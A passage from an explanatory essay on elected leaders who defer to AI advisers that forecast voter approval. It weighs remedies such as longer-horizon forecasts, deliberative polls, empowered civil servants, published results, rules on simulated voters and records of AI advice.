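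Approval also protects people only while losing it has consequences for the leader. As long as courts, soldiers and workers would enforce an election result, the leader has to keep enough voters satisfied, and the adviser has to take account of everything those voters notice. Once the leader could safely ignore the result, following the forecasts would depend on the leader's goodwill. The leader might follow them for years, and voters might continue to approve, but the leader could switch the adviser off as soon as it recommended something inconvenient, such as resigning.

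The kind of decision also matters. When a leader defers over the size of a rebate, or even over the levy, voters who come to regret the result can elect someone who will change it, although they can't get back what a flood has destroyed. Electoral rules, the independence of the courts and the right to inspect the government's AI are different, because people use them to correct other decisions. If a popular law abolishes the electoral commission, for example, people who come to regret it may have no fair election in which to say so. An adviser that scores policies by approval gives these safeguards no special weight.

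## Which rules and institutions would limit pandering?

A government could limit pandering by changing what the adviser forecasts, who makes the decision, what voters see, or which decisions the adviser may influence. Most of the support for these remedies comes from formal models. The field evidence mostly concerns related problems, such as corruption and electricity prices.

### A different forecast

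An adviser could forecast what voters will think once they know how a policy turned out. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant gave much better advice after training on simulated outcomes. This is good evidence that the choice of target affects the quality of advice, at least when results arrive quickly.

Having the AI adviser forecast approval ten years ahead, instead of on election day, corrects its advice but not the leader's motives. The ten-year forecast favours raising the levy, but doing so would probably leave the government about six points less popular at the next election. A leader who wants to win can change the horizon back to election day or ask another chatbot. Someone outside the leader's office would have to enforce the ten-year horizon, and could probably do so only for the official adviser.

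Another option is to forecast what the public would think after deliberating. In a deliberative poll, a cross-section of the public answers a survey, studies the arguments on both sides, discusses them and answers again. This deals with voters' ignorance before the decision, so they don't have to learn from a disaster such as a flood.

South Korea held such a poll in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for panel members who took a side. At first, 57.0% wanted to resume construction. This rose to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day discussion session. These figures leave out undecided people, so they don't show how many made up their minds. One poll also can't show how far informed opinion usually moves, and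 Koreans may already have known the main arguments about nuclear power.

If deliberation produced a shift of that size, the levy's pre-flood approval would rise from 44% to 46.3%. If nothing else changed, the adviser would still recommend the rebate at any horizon shorter than about four years.

Deliberation can improve people's reasoning without much changing the overall levels of support. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes an index that compares how similar two people's reasons are with how similarly they rank the policies. For example, two residents who agree about the flood risk and what households can afford should rank the levy and the rebate similarly. Researchers have used the index in nineteen citizens' assemblies and similar events, and it reliably rises when deliberation goes well. But a leader who looks only at the final percentage won't notice this improvement.

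Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, so governments will be tempted to simulate them. Jang and colleagues tried this with six language models, creating 498 agents per model from the survey records of Shin-Kori respondents. Before any discussion, support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, most agents in all six models favored halting it, the opposite of the real result. Discussion seemed to matter little, because agents that couldn't see one another's arguments ended with similar views.

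Flechtner found a related problem in 1,980 simulated discussions on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The AI groups started with about a third of the human groups' diversity of views. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's views usually move closer together.

An adviser therefore can't yet replace real people in a deliberative poll, but it might help prepare one. Jang and colleagues suggest using AI debates to find arguments, since their agents produced varied reasons on both sides. A government could use an AI debate to draft a briefing on the levy, have the engineers check it, and give it to a few hundred residents.

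A government could also require every forecast of a policy's approval to come with a forecast of the policy's results. This would help most with leaders who stay uninformed. The official in the earlier example skipped the engineers' report because reading it took effort and acting on it risked defeat. That official would have followed the report's findings if they had already been on the desk. An official with an office-holding motive (δ) well above 1 would still pander, but could no longer claim not to have known. The main expense would be employing enough engineers to produce independent estimates. Even then, a flood agency that wanted a bigger budget might exaggerate the risk.

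### Officials who can overrule the leader

Taking decisions away from elected leaders removes their temptation to pander, so Maskin and Tirole would leave highly technical questions, and those that threaten minorities, to judges or appointed officials. The field evidence is mixed. Judges who depended on politicians for reappointment still followed public opinion, so insulating judges from that pressure probably requires secure tenure. Insulation can also leave consumers worse off, as the higher electricity bills under appointed regulators suggest.

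A government could instead give civil servants some power to overrule politicians. In Lodato and colleagues' model, a politician and a civil servant each propose a policy, and λ is the probability that the civil servant's proposal wins if they disagree. It is close to zero where politicians fully control civil servants and close to one for an independent central bank.

Suppose dishonest politicians and civil servants always want the levy, because construction firms pay them. Voters then take the rebate as a sign of honesty, and an honest politician may pay the rebate even when the levy is right. One reason to do so is to keep a dishonest successor out of office. This reason becomes weaker as civil servants gain power, because it then matters less who the politician is.

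Civil servants may deter pandering only among politicians within a narrow range of ambition. Suppose the rebate is right 60% of the time, 70% of politicians are honest, and a politician counts each right policy as one point. An honest politician who values a term in office at 0.85 points stops pandering once civil servants win more than about 17% of disagreements. One who values it at less than 0.82 points wouldn't have pandered anyway, and one who values it at more than one point panders even when civil servants win nearly every disagreement.

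Civil servants can also correct a bad decision after a politician makes it, but honest ones don't always want to. A civil servant who suspects that the politician is honest may accept the wrong policy now to help them win re-election. On the figures above, this makes sense only if wrongly raising the levy would do more than five times as much harm as wrongly paying the rebate. With floods, wrongly paying the rebate seems more likely to be the worse mistake, so honest civil servants would resist the wrong policy.

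Civil servants have even less reason to go along with a leader who defers to an AI adviser, because they can't learn anything about the leader's honesty from the adviser's choice. If 70% of civil servants are honest and civil servants win half of their disagreements with the leader, a leader who defers to a perfect approval forecast would get the right policy 71% of the time, compared with 60% without them.

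The drawback is that voters can't dismiss a dishonest civil servant. They also can't tell who made a decision, so they may remove an honest politician because of a civil servant's correction. Lodato and colleagues base their claim that an intermediate amount of influence can be best for voters on numerical examples, and in some of their other examples it is the worst.

A government might reduce these drawbacks by splitting the decision. An independent flood agency could set the height of the flood banks, and elected politicians could decide how to divide the cost. Voters would still have a say on the question they know more about, but politicians would have to fund banks they might not have chosen.

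### Showing results before advice

In Prat's example, experts ignored their own evidence once the public could see their choices as well as the results. Publicity can have a similar effect on a leader whose competence nobody doubts. Voters who fear that their leader is an ideologue will look for signs of it in every choice they can see, so a leader who would have raised the levy in secret may pay the rebate instead if voters can see the decision.

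Prat finds that revealing choices is safer when voters are more likely to see the results. An expert who copies the expected choice fools people only until the policy fails. In Prat's example of a health reform, the public sees the main provisions immediately, but the effects take years to develop. Flood banks are a more extreme case, because the public may not see whether they work until there is a flood.

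The best field evidence for publishing results comes from Brazil. Alt and Lowry (2010), in *Transparency and Accountability*, cite Ferraz and Finan's finding that public audits of municipalities reduced corruption and made incumbents more likely to keep their jobs. The audits revealed misuse of money rather than popular but mistaken policies, but the finding suggests that politicians respond when voters can check on them.

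The evidence that revealing choices does harm is weaker. Prat points to American pension funds, whose professional investors question managers closely about strategy. One study suggested that these funds did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways.

Engineers could inspect the old banks every year, without waiting for a flood, and publish what they find. This would raise q, the chance that voters learn the outcome in time. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a congruent official with a δ of 2 stops pandering once q reaches 25%, but q is only 6% if voters have to wait for a flood. Inspections cost money, though, and voters would have to read the results and believe them.

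Journalists could also help voters find out. In Ashworth and Shotts's model, as Stanford GSB describes it, media commentary usually reduces pandering, but unbiased commentators who sometimes make mistakes can make it worse.

This can happen in the earlier example of a leader who wants to look competent, if the challenger has a 42% chance of being able and the other figures stay the same. Without commentary, voters re-elect the leader after either policy, so the leader acts on their own information.

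Now suppose a commentator judges every policy and is right 65% of the time. If the commentator criticises the rebate, voters still give the leader a 48% chance of being able and re-elect them. If the commentator criticises the levy, that chance falls to 38% and voters choose the challenger. The table shows how many right policies a less able leader can expect to choose in office over two terms, if their information favours the levy now:

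| Commentator | Raises the levy | Pays the rebate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Judges every policy and is right 65% of the time | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Criticises only when certain, catching a fifth of mistakes | 1.15 | 1.02 |

The commentator who judges every policy tempts the leader to pander, because even a sound levy might attract unfair criticism. The commentator in the bottom row is like the "yes man" in Ashworth and Shotts's model, who criticises a leader only on overwhelming evidence. This lets the leader raise a sound levy without fearing unfair criticism, even though it sounds like bad journalism. The model assumes that voters are rational and the media unbiased, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens.

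A published forecast of a policy's results would work much like a commentator's assessment. If the engineers are usually right, publishing their estimate should reduce pandering. If their estimate is little better than a guess, publishing it could deter leaders from unpopular policies that would have worked.

Publishing an approval forecast is riskier. Voters would learn from it that the leader expected people to dislike the levy, but not whether the levy is right. Some would admire the leader's courage for going ahead anyway, while others would suspect a deal with a construction firm. A leader who followed the forecast would avoid that suspicion, so publishing it before the election could encourage deference.

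Prat's results suggest releasing such advice only once voters can judge the decision. When he wrote in 2005, Sweden did not let citizens see the internal recommendations behind a decision until the government had carried it out. More than thirty countries had open-government codes by then, and all of them allowed some secrecy while officials were deciding. For flood banks, the results could take decades, so a government might instead release the advice on a fixed date after the next election. Voters at that election would then have to judge the leader without seeing the forecast.

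### Limits on simulated voters

Some rules would restrict what a government or party may do with a simulation. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose a set for political parties that use simulated focus groups. The rules depend on what the party wants to learn, how much harm a mistake would do, and how closely the simulation draws on real people:

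| Purpose | Harm from a mistake | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how people form and defend their views | Any | A focus group of real people, with AI only assisting |
| Comparing messages or options | Low, such as internal brainstorming | Invented personas, with or without data on real people |
| Comparing messages or options | Moderate, such as allocating staff | A simulation based on real data, with people correcting it where possible |
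| Comparing messages or options | High, such as paid advertising | A simulation that people have corrected, then live groups or experiments before the decision |

Novelli told Karpas that deciding whether to ally with another party is also too risky to base on a simulation. Choosing between the rebate and the levy would presumably count as high-risk too. The adviser could suggest five versions of the levy, but the government would have to test them with real people before adopting one.

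These rules guard mainly against false forecasts. If live groups confirm that people prefer the rebate, a leader can obey every rule in the table and still pander. Novelli and colleagues warn that parties could start using simulations to choose policies because they are predicted to be popular. They propose that a simulation may inform what a party tests but never what it endorses. That principle would rule out deference, but a party would have to enforce it on its own leader.

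They also want one team to commission simulations and another to interpret them, someone with the power to demand another simulation or a live group, and outside audits for high-risk uses. These safeguards would make it harder to run simulations until one gives the desired answer. Suppose repeated simulations of the levy's approval average 44%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A minister who ran ten and reported only the highest would, on average, report about 47%.

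Novelli and colleagues illustrate their rules with an invented campaign but don't test whether the rules improve decisions. The boundaries are also loose. The rules allow simulations based on real data for moderate risks, but the party in the example faces a moderate risk, decides that such a simulation isn't enough, and turns to live groups. Following the rules would also take time, which is scarce in a campaign, and rivals might not follow them.

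There is stronger evidence for continuing to survey real people. Jang and colleagues compared AI personas with a Korean survey that asked whether climate spending should go first to defences against floods and heatwaves or to renewable energy. Among real people, 70% chose defences, compared with 97% of the personas. A government that relied on the personas would have overestimated support for putting defences first by 27 percentage points. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also warns against substituting simulated samples for surveys, particularly for groups rare in the training data.

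Human surveys also need protection from fake AI responses. Researchers at Dartmouth built an AI respondent that passed nearly every check for inattentive or fake participants, according to Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study*. In several major polls before the 2024 US election, a few dozen such responses would have reversed the predicted result. A government could interview people face to face, which would cost more, or at least verify respondents' identities.

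### Records of AI advice

Records would let investigators, and eventually voters, see what a leader knew. House Democrats have already told President Trump that the law requires him to preserve his exchanges with Grok. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues more generally that leaders should say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. She warns that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones behind its answer, so someone has to take the time to check them. When an answer isn't easy to find, she also consults several independent models, preferably from different countries. Comparing them might expose one company's bias, but if a leader asks which policy will be most popular, every model may correctly answer that it is the rebate.

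Record-keeping can make advice less frank. In 1974 the US Supreme Court defended some confidentiality for presidents because "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor". Publicity can affect what leaders ask a chatbot, even if it doesn't affect how the chatbot answers. A leader who expects to see the exchange in a newspaper might never ask whether the old banks are safe, or might ask on a private phone. Keeping records from the start but releasing them later would reduce this problem without removing it.

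A useful record would state whose approval the adviser was told to maximize, by what date, and among which policies. It would also include the adviser's answer, the forecast of each policy's results, and the leader's decision. A series of such records would make pandering much easier to identify. Suppose the approval forecast and the results forecast favour different policies in 30 of a government's decisions. A leader who chose the more popular policy in 15 of them was probably weighing both forecasts, but one who did so in 29 would need to show what other evidence they had.
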